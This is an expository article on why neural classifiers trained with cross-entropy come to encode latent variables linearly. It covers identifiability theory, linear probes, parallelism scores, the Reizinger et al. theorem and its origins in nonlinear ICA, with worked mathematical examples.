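# Linear encoding of latent variables in supervised networks: theory and evidence

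## What does it mean to encode a latent variable linearly?

Most of a neural network classifier turns an input, such as a picture, into a list of numbers, and a final layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers to score each label. Training specifies the pictures and their labels but not the numbers in between. Researchers often find that a weighted sum of these numbers can also recover facts about the picture that the labels don't include, such as where an object sits in the frame. A quantity like this, which helps generate the data but isn't observed directly, is called a latent variable. Theoretical work from the last decade tries to explain why training on labels should make latent variables recoverable by a weighted sum.

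The question grew out of separate lines of work. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that in a language model's word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman". Independent component analysis, an older branch of statistics, studies when the separate sources behind a mixed signal can be recovered, such as the voices in a recording of a crowded room. Recovery is possible under fairly mild conditions if the mixing is linear, but not if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. Darmois constructed a counterexample in 1952, and the review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) concludes that independence of the sources is too weak an assumption to identify them. Later work made recovery possible by adding side information, such as the time of each observation. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the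 Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary class labels as the side information.

Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, arrived at a similar idea called the "linear representation hypothesis", a phrase popularized by *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The hypothesis is that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, the space whose coordinates are the neurons' outputs. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers using the phrase up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Smith (2024) pointed out in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that the hypothesis could mean either that all the features a network uses are linear directions (the strong form) or that some are (the weak form).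 Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. The weak form is also very hard to refute, as Lee and colleagues complain, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

Whether a network encodes latent variables linearly matters for transfer learning and for reading and editing the network's internals. In transfer learning, engineers keep a trained network fixed and fit only a new final layer for a new task. This works well if the new task depends on variables that a weighted sum of the network's activations can extract. Similarly, if a network encodes "the object is large" linearly, an investigator can measure that variable by projecting the activations onto a direction and can try to change it by adding a vector to them. Measuring the variable successfully doesn't establish that the network uses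 it to produce its output, so the investigator has to intervene on the network to find out.

### From latent variables to class scores

Suppose a computer program draws pictures of a single object from four numbers: horizontal position, vertical position, size, and a shape parameter that runs from square to disc. These numbers are the latent variables, written as a vector $z$ with $n = 4$ entries. The program is a function $g$, and the picture is $x = g(z)$. We assume that different settings of $z$ always produce different pictures, because no network could distinguish two settings that produced the same one.

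Pixels depend on $z$ in a highly nonlinear way. Averaging a picture of a disc on the left with one of the same disc on the right gives two faint discs rather than one disc in the middle.

The encoder $f$ is the part of the network that turns a picture into a vector of $m$ numbers, the representation $f(x)$. The linear head is a matrix $U$ with one row $u_k$ for each of the $K$ classes, and the score of class $k$ is the weighted sum $u_k \cdot f(x)$. The softmax function then converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total:

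$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(u_k \cdot f(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(u_j \cdot f(x))}.$$

Training adjusts $f$ and $U$ together to reduce the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over examples with correct label $y$. Confident wrong answers cost a great deal under this measure, and the lowest attainable value goes to a network whose probabilities match the true ones. The total in the denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels when one takes the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities:

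$$\log \frac{p(k \mid x)}{p(j \mid x)} = (u_k - u_j) \cdot f(x).$$

Whatever the encoder does, then, the log-odds are linear in the representation.

The theory also usually assumes a log-linear posterior, meaning that the true label probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(W^* z)$ for some fixed matrix $W^*$ with $K$ rows. Adding the same vector to every row of $W^*$ shifts all scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we subtract the average row from each row. The rank $r$ of the resulting matrix is the effective latent dimension, the number of independent directions in latent space on which the labels depend. If the labels depend only on the shape parameter, $r$ is 1 even though $n$ is 4.

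The claim about linear encoding concerns neither $f$ nor $g$ alone but the composition $h = f \circ g$, which goes straight from latent variables to representation. Both $g$ and $f$ may be wildly nonlinear. The claim is that the encoder undoes the nonlinearity of the renderer, leaving

$$h(z) \approx A z + b$$

for some matrix $A$ and constant vector $b$. (Strictly this is an affine map; most of the literature says "linear" and removes $b$ by centring the data.) Under such an $h$, averaging the representations of the left-hand disc and the right-hand disc does give the representation of a disc in the middle.

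### Identifiability, and why "up to a linear map" is good enough

A statistical model is identifiable when no two different settings of its parameters produce the same probabilities. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, write this condition as $p_{\theta'} = p_{\theta^*} \Rightarrow \theta' = \theta^*$. Deep networks trivially fail it, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but leaves every output the same.

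The solution is to require only that models that produce the same probabilities agree up to a stated kind of transformation. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), strong identifiability allows only reordering, rescaling and shifting of the coordinates, while weak identifiability allows multiplication by a matrix as well as a shift.

Definitions of linear identifiability also differ in what they compare. Roeder and colleagues compare two trained networks with each other, whereas Reizinger and colleagues compare a network at the global optimum of its training loss with the latent variables that generated the data. Two networks could match each other perfectly while both encoded position along the same curve rather than a straight line. For latent variables, the comparison with the truth is the one that matters, and linear identifiability in this sense holds when every optimal encoder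 equals $z$ up to a linear map.

Cross-entropy alone can determine the encoder at best up to an invertible linear map. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing the encoder $f$ by $Mf$ and the head $U$ by $UM^{-1}$ leaves the scores unchanged, because $UM^{-1}Mf(x) = Uf(x)$. The two versions therefore have the same cross-entropy on any amount of labelled data.

The remaining freedom in $A$ and $b$ matters little when we use weighted sums of neurons. Suppose one neuron outputs position plus size and another outputs position minus size. Neither encodes position alone, and the first can't distinguish a small object on the right from a large one on the left. But half their sum is position and half their difference is size. In general, if the columns of $A$ are linearly independent, some matrix $A^+$ satisfies $A^+A = I$, so $z = A^+(h(z) - b)$. A new linear head can therefore compute any linear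 function of the true latent variables from the representation. However, single neurons need not have a clear meaning, and distances may not be preserved. $A$ may stretch size and shrink position, so two pictures with nearby representations need not have nearby latents.

### Three claims that go by one name

"The network represents position linearly" can mean that position is linearly decodable, that the encoder as a whole is linear in $z$, or that position has a fixed direction regardless of the other variables' values. People conflate these meanings, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

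**Decodability.** A variable $z_j$ is linearly decodable if some weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, plus a constant, predicts it. The instrument for checking is a linear probe. An experimenter freezes the network, collects representations of inputs whose $z_j$ is on record, fits the weights, and scores the predictions $\hat z_j$ on fresh inputs by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (z_j - \hat z_j)^2}{\sum (z_j - \bar z_j)^2},$$

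where $\bar z_j$ is the mean. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean.

A linear probe can score highly even on an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two latent variables through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 neurons wide, probes reached an $R^2$ of nearly 1. This happens because weighted sums of enough different curved functions of $z$ can approximate almost any smooth function of $z$, including $z$ itself.

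**A linear encoder.** Here the demand falls on the representation: $f(x) = Az + b + \varepsilon$, with the remainder $\varepsilon$ small compared with the part that is linear in $z$. To test it, Kutluozen and colleagues run the regression backwards, predicting the representation from the latents:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - Az - b \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E} f(x) \rVert^2},$$

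with $A$ and $b$ fitted by least squares. The usual probe score is then the forward $R^2$. In the same simulation, the untrained network's reverse $R^2$ levelled off near 0.2. At a width of 1,024 neurons, networks trained to output the two latents scored 0.78, or 0.99 if training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Forward $R^2$ was 1.000 for both trained versions and could not have told them apart. Reverse $R^2$ has a weakness of its own, though. It depends on the experimenter's list of latents, and a network that also encoded background colour, quite linearly, would lose points if colour were missing from the list.

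A linear encoder guarantees that the variables can be decoded when the representation has room for all of them, meaning that the columns of $A$ are independent. This guarantee can fail under superposition, where a network packs in more features than it has neurons by relying on few of them being active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that, with $n$ features of which at most $k$ are active, about $k \log(n/k)$ neurons suffice to store them linearly if the decoder may be nonlinear. If the decoder must be linear too, the number of neurons needed grows roughly with $k^2$.

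**A fixed direction.** Making the object larger moves its representation somewhere. Does it move the same way for objects on the left as for objects on the right? The parallelism score, which Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used on recordings from monkeys' brains, measures this. For binary latents, let $\Delta_k(\alpha)$ be the mean representation when variable $k$ is $+1$, minus the mean when it is $-1$, with the other variables held at the setting $\alpha$. The score for a pair of settings is the cosine of the angle between the two differences:

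$$\mathrm{PS}_k(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{\Delta_k(\alpha_1) \cdot \Delta_k(\alpha_2)}{\lVert \Delta_k(\alpha_1) \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_k(\alpha_2) \rVert}.$$

*A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) averages it over all pairs of settings and then over variables. An exactly linear encoder has $\Delta_k(\alpha)$ equal to twice the $k$-th column of $A$ for every $\alpha$, so its score is 1, provided no column is zero. The converse doesn't hold because the score depends only on means, and the means for two positions, left and right, don't show whether the path between them is straight.

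### The square and the tetrahedron

A small example shows how these differ. Let size $s$ be $+1$ for large and $-1$ for small, and let position $c$ be $+1$ for right and $-1$ for left. There are then four kinds of picture, each with a mean representation. We ignore the scatter within each kind.

When the four means form a square, the mean for $(s, c)$ is at the point $(s, c)$ in the plane. Changing the size from small to large moves the mean by $(2, 0)$ on either side of the frame, and changing the side from left to right moves it by $(0, 2)$ at either size, so parallelism is 1.

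If the four means are at the four coordinate unit vectors in four dimensions (large-right at $e_1$, large-left at $e_2$, small-right at $e_3$, small-left at $e_4$), every pair is the same distance apart, so they form a regular tetrahedron. Enlarging an object on the right moves the mean by $e_1 - e_3$, and enlarging one on the left moves it by $e_2 - e_4$. The dot product of these steps is zero, so parallelism is 0 for size. It is also 0 for position, where the steps are $e_1 - e_2$ and $e_3 - e_4$.

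A linear probe can nevertheless recover both latents from the tetrahedron without error. The weights $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ return $s$, and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ return $c$. The weights $(1, -1, -1, 1)$ return the product $sc$, which separates large-right and small-left from the other two combinations, a split that no straight line can make on the square.

| | Square | Tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|
| Forward $R^2$, size or position | 1 | 1 |
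| Reverse $R^2$ | 1 | 2/3 |
| Parallelism score | 1 | 0 |
| Size probe fitted on the right, tested on the left | perfect | chance |
| Linear probe for the product $sc$ | fails | perfect |

Any function of two binary latents has the form $r_0 + s\,a + c\,b + sc\,d$ for some vectors $r_0, a, b, d$. For the tetrahedron, $a$, $b$ and $d$ are orthogonal and equally long, so each of the last three terms accounts for a third of the variance. The $sc$ term is not linear in the latents, so the reverse $R^2$ is only 2/3. With $n$ binary latents and a separate unit vector for each of the $2^n$ combinations, forward $R^2$ stays at 1 while reverse $R^2$ falls to $n/(2^n - 1)$, which is 4/15 for four latents and about 0.01 for ten.

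The row about transfer is the one with practical consequences. A size probe fitted only on right-hand objects points along $e_1 - e_3$. Both left-hand means project to zero on that direction, so the probe cannot separate them. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give the general relation. If the projected scores are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the experimenter re-centres them for the new condition, the error rate there is about

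$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\Delta$ is the size step in the new condition and $\alpha$ is the parallelism. At $\alpha = 0$ this is one half, a coin toss, however far apart the means are.

The same decomposition covers intermediate cases. With size vector $a$ and interaction vector $d$, the size step is $2(a + d)$ on the right and $2(a - d)$ on the left. If $a$ and $d$ are orthogonal, the cosine between the two steps is $\alpha = (1 - \nu)/(1 + \nu)$, where $\nu = \lVert d \rVert^2 / \lVert a \rVert^2$ is the strength of the interaction relative to size. For example, if $d$ is half as long as $a$, then $\nu = 1/4$ and $\alpha = 0.6$.

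If parallelism is 1 for both latents, the four means form a parallelogram (unless they all lie on one line), but not necessarily a square. There is an argument that right angles matter too. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that linear readouts trained on some combinations of concepts can work on all combinations only if the representation is a sum of one part per concept, with the parts for different concepts orthogonal. The proof covers binary concepts and makes the demanding assumption that retraining on any other admissible set of combinations leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

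Experiments have also found a gap between decoding and transfer. Bernardi and colleagues trained monkeys on a task that switched without warning between two sets of rules. Just after an image appeared, a linear decoder could tell from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex which set was in force, with about 0.9 accuracy. When they fitted the decoder on some task conditions and tested it on others, it did no better than chance. Artificial networks can fall between the two shapes. In a convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on rendered three-dimensional objects, parallelism did not rise steadily during training and levelled off well below 1.

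## Why would training on class labels recover latent variables up to a linear map?

Parallelism and reverse $R^2$ measure how linear an encoder is, but they don't explain why training on labels should make it linear. Reizinger and colleagues assumed a particular data generating process, which specifies how labels, latent variables and observations arise from one another. They proved that any network that reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy on data from this process has an exactly linear $h$.

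### Clusters on a sphere

In this process the label comes first. There are $K$ equally likely classes, and each class $c$ has a vector $v_c$ of length 1 that marks the centre of its examples in latent space. The latent vector $z$ also has length 1, so it lies on a sphere (a circle if $n = 2$). Given the class, $z$ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the analogue of a round bell curve for points on a sphere:

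$$p(z \mid c) = C\, e^{\kappa\, v_c \cdot z}.$$

The density is highest where $z$ points the same way as $v_c$, and the concentration $\kappa$ sets how tightly the points cluster there. At $\kappa = 0$ they spread evenly over the sphere. The constant $C$ depends on $\kappa$ and the number of dimensions but not on the direction of $v_c$, so it is the same for every class.

The generator $g$ turns $z$ into an observation $x$. It must be continuous and, as before, one-to-one, but it can otherwise be arbitrarily complicated. The network has a continuous encoder with as many outputs as there are latent variables ($m = n$), followed by a linear head.

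The network's task is to predict $c$ from $x$. Since $x$ determines $z$, the ideal prediction is the probability of each class given $z$, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\, p(c)}{\sum_j p(z \mid j)\, p(j)} = \frac{e^{\kappa\, v_c \cdot z}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa\, v_j \cdot z}}.$$

The constant $C$ and the class frequency $1/K$ appear in every term, so they cancel, leaving a log-linear posterior, $\mathrm{softmax}(W^* z)$, where row $c$ of $W^*$ is $w^*_c = \kappa v_c$. The bell-shaped clusters matter to the proof mainly because they lead to this formula.

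### From matching probabilities to a linear encoder

The first step is to remove the generator from the problem. Because $g$ is continuous and one-to-one on a sphere, its inverse is also continuous, and Tietze's extension theorem, a standard result in topology, extends that inverse to all possible inputs. So for any continuous function $h$ of the latent variables, some continuous encoder $f$ satisfies $f(g(z)) = h(z)$. Searching for the best encoder is therefore the same as searching for the best $h$, however complicated the mapping from latent variables to pixels is. In practice, this assumes that the network is flexible enough to invert the generator.

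The second step concerns the loss. If $q$ denotes the network's probabilities, the expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = H(c \mid z) + \mathbb{E}_z\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid z)\big).$$

The first part is the uncertainty about the label that remains even when $z$ is known, and no network can reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting $q$ when the truth is $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ agree. A network with $h(z) = z$ and $u_c = \kappa v_c$ makes it zero. Every global minimiser must therefore do the same, so its predicted probabilities equal the true ones for almost every $z$, and by continuity for every $z$.

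Now take the log-odds of any two classes $c$ and $j$ on both sides. The softmax denominators drop out, leaving

$$(u_c - u_j) \cdot h(z) = (w^*_c - w^*_j) \cdot z.$$

The rest of the argument follows from this equation. The left side is linear in the representation because the head is linear, and the right side is linear in the latent variables because the posterior is log-linear.

A single pair of classes pins down only one weighted sum of the representation's coordinates. To pin down all $n$, pick a reference class 0 and $n$ other classes, and stack the equations into $D\,h(z) = B z$, where $D$ has rows $u_i - u_0$ and $B$ has rows $w^*_i - w^*_0$. Suppose $B$ is invertible. Then $D$ must be invertible as well. If some weights $a$ combined the rows of $D$ to give zero, they would make $a^\top B z$ zero for every $z$ on the sphere, which is possible only if $a$ is itself zero. Multiplying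 by the inverse gives

$$h(z) = D^{-1} B\, z = A z.$$

Reizinger and colleagues give a longer proof. They first show that $h$ never maps two different latent vectors to the same point. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from this sphere into a space of only $n-1$ dimensions maps some pair of opposite points to the same point. The outputs of $h$ must therefore span all $n$ dimensions, and linearity follows.

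Assuming that $B$ is invertible constrains the class vectors. Reizinger and colleagues require them to form an "affine generator system", meaning that every vector in the latent space equals $\sum_c \alpha_c v_c$ for some coefficients $\alpha_c$ that add up to 1. Equivalently, the differences $v_c - v_0$ must span the space. The class vectors can span the space without meeting this condition, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ span the plane, but with only these two classes the log-odds are $\kappa(z_1 - z_2)$, so the labels carry no information about $z_1 + z_2$ beyond what $z_1 - z_2$ implies. In three dimensions, four class vectors whose tips lie on one circle of latitude also fail, because all their differences are horizontal and the log-odds therefore don't depend on height.

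The condition requires at least $n + 1$ classes for $n$ latent variables, so a classifier with 1,000 classes could satisfy it for at most 999. Given enough classes, vectors placed at random satisfy it with probability 1.

### Three classes on a circle

Take $n = 2$ and $\kappa = 2$, with class vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

$$v_A = (1, 0), \quad v_B = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}), \quad v_C = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}).$$

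At $z = (1, 0)$ the true scores $2 v_c \cdot z$ are 2, −1 and −1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 0.37 and 0.37, so the probabilities are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Even at the centre of class A, about one example in eleven has a label other than A.

Suppose training has ended at the global minimum with a head whose rows are $u_A = (1, 0)$, $u_B = (0, 1)$ and $u_C = (0, 0)$. The network's scores are then $h_1$, $h_2$ and 0, so $h_1$ must equal the log-odds of A against C, and $h_2$ the log-odds of B against C:

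$$h_1 = 2(v_A - v_C) \cdot z \approx 3 z_1 + 1.73\, z_2, \qquad h_2 = 2(v_B - v_C) \cdot z \approx 3.46\, z_2.$$

| Angle of $z$ | $z$ | Probabilities of A, B, C | $h(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 0.91, 0.045, 0.045 | (3, 0) |
| 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | (3, 3) |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 0.15, 0.83, 0.03 | (1.73, 3.46) |

Solving the two equations for the latent variables gives $z_2 = h_2 / 3.46$ and $z_1 = (h_1 - h_2/2)/3$. A different head would give a different representation $h$. For example, if the head had rows $2v_A$, $2v_B$ and $2v_C$, $h$ would equal $z$. With any head, though, $h$ and $z$ are related by a matrix.

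The 60° row shows why a curved encoder has a higher loss. The 0° and 90° rows already fix the differences between the head's weight vectors, so the head can't be adjusted to fit 60°. If the encoder produced $(3, 2)$ there instead of $(3, 3)$, the network would predict probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, when the true values are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. This would raise the cross-entropy at that point by about 0.12 nats.

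The encoder is guaranteed to be linear only if the model matches the true class probabilities exactly. Accuracy alone is not enough, because multiplying $h(z)$ by a positive factor that varies smoothly with $z$ makes the encoder nonlinear without changing which class scores highest. This is why it matters that the true labels are uncertain and that training reaches the optimum.

### Do labels cause latents, or latents labels?

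Nothing after the Bayes' rule step needed a sphere. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, take the log-linear posterior itself as the assumption and let the latent variables range over other spaces. Their Theorem 4.1 requires a continuous, invertible generator, a continuous encoder with $m \ge r$ outputs, and training that reaches a global minimum. Every such minimum then satisfies

$$h(z) = A z + \nu(z), \qquad U A = W^*,$$

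where $A$ has rank $r$ and $\nu(z)$ is a remainder, possibly nonlinear, that the head maps to zero. (The second equation holds once we centre the rows of $U$ as well as those of $W^*$.)

The proof follows the same steps as before. When $m \ge r$, the network can factor $W^*$ into a head and a linear encoder, so it can match the true probabilities exactly, and the log-odds equation follows. The stacked matrix of head differences may not be square, so Zhou and Klindt use a pseudoinverse, which recovers the part of $h(z)$ that affects the scores and leaves the rest as $\nu(z)$. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem is the case $m = n = r$, where the representation cannot contain a remainder.

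The general form covers two causal models. In the first, labels cause latents. For example, someone decides which digit to draw, and that choice influences the slant and thickness of the strokes. The clusters on a sphere fit this model. Zhou and Klindt add a version with non-negative latents, in which each $z_i$ has an exponential distribution whose rate $\lambda_i$ depends on the class. The log of the density is then $-\sum_i \lambda_i z_i + \sum_i \log \lambda_i$. If the classes are equally likely and the product of the rates is the same for every class, the second sum cancels from the log-odds and the posterior is again log-linear. For example, let three classes have rates $(1, 4)$, $(4, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, each with product 4. The log-odds of the first class are $3z_1 - 3z_2$ against the second and $z_1 - 2z_2$ against the third. These two combinations are linearly independent, so $r =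 2$ and the labels determine both latents up to a linear map.

In the second story, latents cause labels. For example, a person looks at an existing photograph of an object with some size and position, and picks a label. Here the latents can have almost any distribution and can even be strongly correlated, which independent component analysis normally rules out. The labels may also depend on only $r < n$ directions in the space of the $n$ latents, in which case only the combinations of latents that affect the labels have to be encoded linearly.

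This second version seems closer to how people build image datasets. It makes much weaker assumptions about the latents, but it requires the labeller's log-odds to be linear in them. The encoding is linear because of this requirement, so the result holds only for coordinates in which the log-odds are linear. Suppose that the log-odds of "truck" against "car" rise in proportion to the logarithm of a vehicle's length. The optimal encoder is then linear in log length and nonlinear in length. An experimenter who probes for length in metres could therefore find a nonlinear encoding in a network that fits the theorem exactly.

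### Where the argument came from

The log-odds argument first appeared in work on signals that change over time. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, considered recordings in which every sensor picks up a nonlinear mixture of independent sources. Their method cuts the recording into time windows and trains a classifier to identify which window each data point came from, using the window's number as the class label. The labels are informative if the sources behave differently in different windows, for instance if one is loud in the third and quiet in the fourth.

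Hyvärinen and Morioka suppose that the log-density of source $s_i$ in window $\tau$ is $\lambda_i(\tau)\, q(s_i)$ plus a constant for that window. The function $q$ stays fixed while the strength $\lambda_i$ changes. At the optimum,

$$q(s) = A\, h(x) + d$$

for some invertible matrix $A$ and constant vector $d$, provided that the differences $\lambda_i(\tau) - \lambda_i(1)$ form a matrix of rank $n$. This is the affine generator condition in another notation, with windows in place of classes.

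The representation in this result is linear in $q(s)$, which may differ from $s$. If the windows differ in the variance of a Gaussian source, $q(s)$ is $-s^2/2$, so the network linearly encodes the square of the source. In the von Mises–Fisher case, the corresponding function is $z$ itself, so the representation is linear in the latents. Hyvärinen and Morioka could also undo the matrix $A$ with ordinary linear independent component analysis, because their sources were independent.

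They tested the method on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine volunteers. They trained a network only on resting sessions, with window numbers as the only labels. A linear classifier could then use the network's features to tell whether the volunteers were receiving sounds, images, touches or nothing in later recordings, and it was more accurate than classifiers that used the competing methods' features.

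Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, replaced the time window with any observed variable $u$ that influences the latents. Their suggestions for $u$ included the text or sound accompanying an image, and a class label, as in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Six years later, Reizinger and colleagues worked out the class-label case for a standard classifier. The earlier theory assumed as many observed dimensions as latent ones, but pictures have far more pixels than latent variables. It also assumed that the latents are independent given $u$, but coordinates on a sphere can't be independent because their squares add up to 1.

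Hyvärinen and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions for a stronger result than recovery up to a linear map. The method recovers each latent separately, up to an invertible function of that latent, if the first and second derivatives of the latents' log-densities, $2n$ numbers in total, vary independently as $u$ changes. Class clusters of the kind described above don't meet this condition. When the log-density of each latent is $\lambda_i(u)\, q_i(s_i)$ plus constants, those derivatives are $\lambda_i q_i'$ and $\lambda_i q_i''$. Both depend on $u$ only through $\lambda_i$, so at most $n$ of the $2n$ numbers can vary independently. A von Mises–Fisher class likewise sets only one number per latent, the matching coordinate of $\kappa v_c$. Even under this theorem, then, labels of this kind can't distinguish the latents from an invertible linear mixture of them.

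The assumption that latents lie on a sphere came from self-supervised learning, which derives its training labels from the data themselves. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) analyses the InfoNCE loss, which trains a network to match an altered copy of a picture to the original in a batch. If the latents are uniform on the sphere and the copy's latent vector follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution around the original's, the optimal encoder again recovers the latents up to a linear map. However, this guarantee applies to the output of the last few layers, which practitioners usually discard after training.

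The remaining link is DIET, the method in *Unsupervised Learning on a DIET* (2023). It treats every training picture as its own class and trains an ordinary linear classifier to output the picture's index in the dataset. Altered copies of a picture keep its index. Reizinger and colleagues show that two changes turn InfoNCE into DIET, apart from a difference in how the vectors are scaled. The first is to compare each picture with the whole dataset instead of a batch. The second is to replace the representation of each candidate picture with a free weight vector, which becomes a row of the linear head.

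The paper's first theorem is about DIET, and replacing the index with the class gives the result for ordinary labels. In the DIET version, all pictures from the same cluster end up with the same row in the head, because their latents have the same distribution and nothing in the data separates them. If training fixes both the representations and the rows of the head to length 1, then $h$ can only rotate or reflect the latents, so it preserves distances. Ordinary classifiers restrict neither length, so for them the theorem guarantees only that $h$ is linear.

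Reizinger and colleagues conclude that an "(almost) arbitrary classification task" suffices, though this depends on how the labels group the data. Splitting a class at random is harmless, even in the extreme case of DIET, but merging classes may not be. If A and B in the circle example shared one label, the log-odds of that label against C would be $\log(e^{2 v_A \cdot z} + e^{2 v_B \cdot z}) - 2 v_C \cdot z$, which is not linear in $z$, so the theorem would no longer apply.

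### Agreement between two networks

Roeder and colleagues had used the same log-odds step in 2020 to compare networks with each other. Take two networks with encoders $f$ and $f'$ and heads $U$ and $U'$, and suppose that they assign the same probabilities to every input. Then for every pair of classes

$$(u'_c - u'_j) \cdot f'(x) = (u_c - u_j) \cdot f(x),$$

and if each head has $m$ independent differences, some invertible matrix turns one representation into the other. Roeder and colleagues call this requirement the diversity condition. For a classifier it means at least $m + 1$ classes.

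This theorem involves no latent variables, so it needs no assumptions about how the data was generated. To relate the later results to it, we can treat the data generating process as the second network, with $g^{-1}$ as its encoder and $W^*$ as its head. Assuming a log-linear posterior then means assuming that the true label probabilities have the same form as those of a network with a linear head. Without that assumption, the two networks in the theorem may encode the same nonlinear function of the latents, up to a linear map.

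Roeder and colleagues tested whether separately trained networks learn the same representation up to a linear map. In a simulation with 18 classes and a two-dimensional representation, they trained two networks from different random starting points. After about 4,000 training steps, a linear map aligned the two representations almost perfectly. In a self-supervised task on small photographs, alignment improved with more data and with wider networks. They also compared four published sizes of the language model GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The final layers, which feed the linear head and are the only ones the theorem covers, were more nearly linear transformations of each other than the earlier layers were.

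Even linear agreement between two networks' representations is guaranteed only when the networks assign exactly equal probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) constructs pairs of models whose probabilities are arbitrarily close but whose representations are far from linearly related.

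## Which assumptions carry the theorem, and what happens when they fail?

An optimal encoder is linear in the latent variables if six assumptions hold together:

- The true log-odds between classes are linear in the latent variables (the log-linear posterior).
- There are enough classes, differing in enough directions, for the log-odds to involve every latent variable.
- The generator is continuous and one-to-one.
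- The encoder is continuous and flexible enough to undo the generator, and a linear head reads its output.
- The representation has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on ($m \ge r$).
- Training reaches the global minimum of the expected cross-entropy.

These conditions are sufficient but not individually necessary, so a network can still be nearly linear when one of them fails. The log-linear posterior assumption matters most, because it determines what the encoder is a linear function of.

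### Linear in what?

Take one latent variable $z$ and two equally likely classes. In class A, $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In class B the mean is also 0 but the variance is 4, so B has the same centre and spreads twice as far. Apart from a shared constant, the log-densities are $-z^2/2$ for A and $-z^2/8 - \ln 2$ for B, so

$$\ln \frac{p(A \mid z)}{p(B \mid z)} = \ln 2 - \tfrac{3}{8} z^2.$$

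At $z = 0$ the odds are two to one in favour of A. At $z = 2$ and $z = -2$ the log-odds are about −0.81, so the probability of A is about 0.31. A network with a one-dimensional representation and a linear head must reproduce these log-odds, so its representation is a multiple of $z^2$ plus a constant. It therefore represents 2 and −2 identically and loses the sign of $z$. A linear probe for $z^2$ would reach an $R^2$ of 1, while a probe for $z$ would score 0, because $z$ and $z^2$ are uncorrelated here. The sign may be visible in the picture, for example as whether an object is left or right of centre, but the labels don't depend on it.

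Hyvärinen and Morioka encountered this loss of sign with signals whose amplitude changes over time. They showed that an analyst could still recover the sign from the observations, because the surface where $z = 0$ divides the observation space in two, and one side can be labelled positive and the other negative. They warned that this may be very difficult in practice. Their simulation used 20 Laplace-distributed sources, for which the encoded function is $-|z|$. They gave the network absolute-value units in its output layer and scored it on how well it recovered that function, not the sources themselves.

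A non-monotonic function of $z$, such as the square, can make it possible to identify the latents individually and not just up to a linear mixture. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) shows this for the case where each latent enters the log-density through a single such function.

If the classes differ in both mean and variance, the log-odds contain a $z$ term and a $z^2$ term. With three or more such classes, the network generally needs two outputs for this one latent, and up to a linear map those outputs trace the parabola $(z, z^2)$. A linear probe can decode $z$ from them perfectly, even though the encoder isn't linear in $z$. Likewise, in the general version of Hyvärinen and Morioka's theorem, if the log-density of each source involves $V$ functions, the representation needs $V$ dimensions per source.

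### Which variables are "the" latent variables?

Suppose we replace an object's size with size cubed and have the renderer take the cube root first. Every picture and label stays the same, so we cannot tell from any amount of data whether the "real" latent variable is size or size cubed. According to the theorem, the encoder is linear in whichever version makes the log-odds linear. A sceptic can object that we are choosing the latent variables to suit the conclusion. For any labelled dataset, we could declare the log-odds to be the latent variables, and a network that matched them would encode them linearly just because its head is linear.

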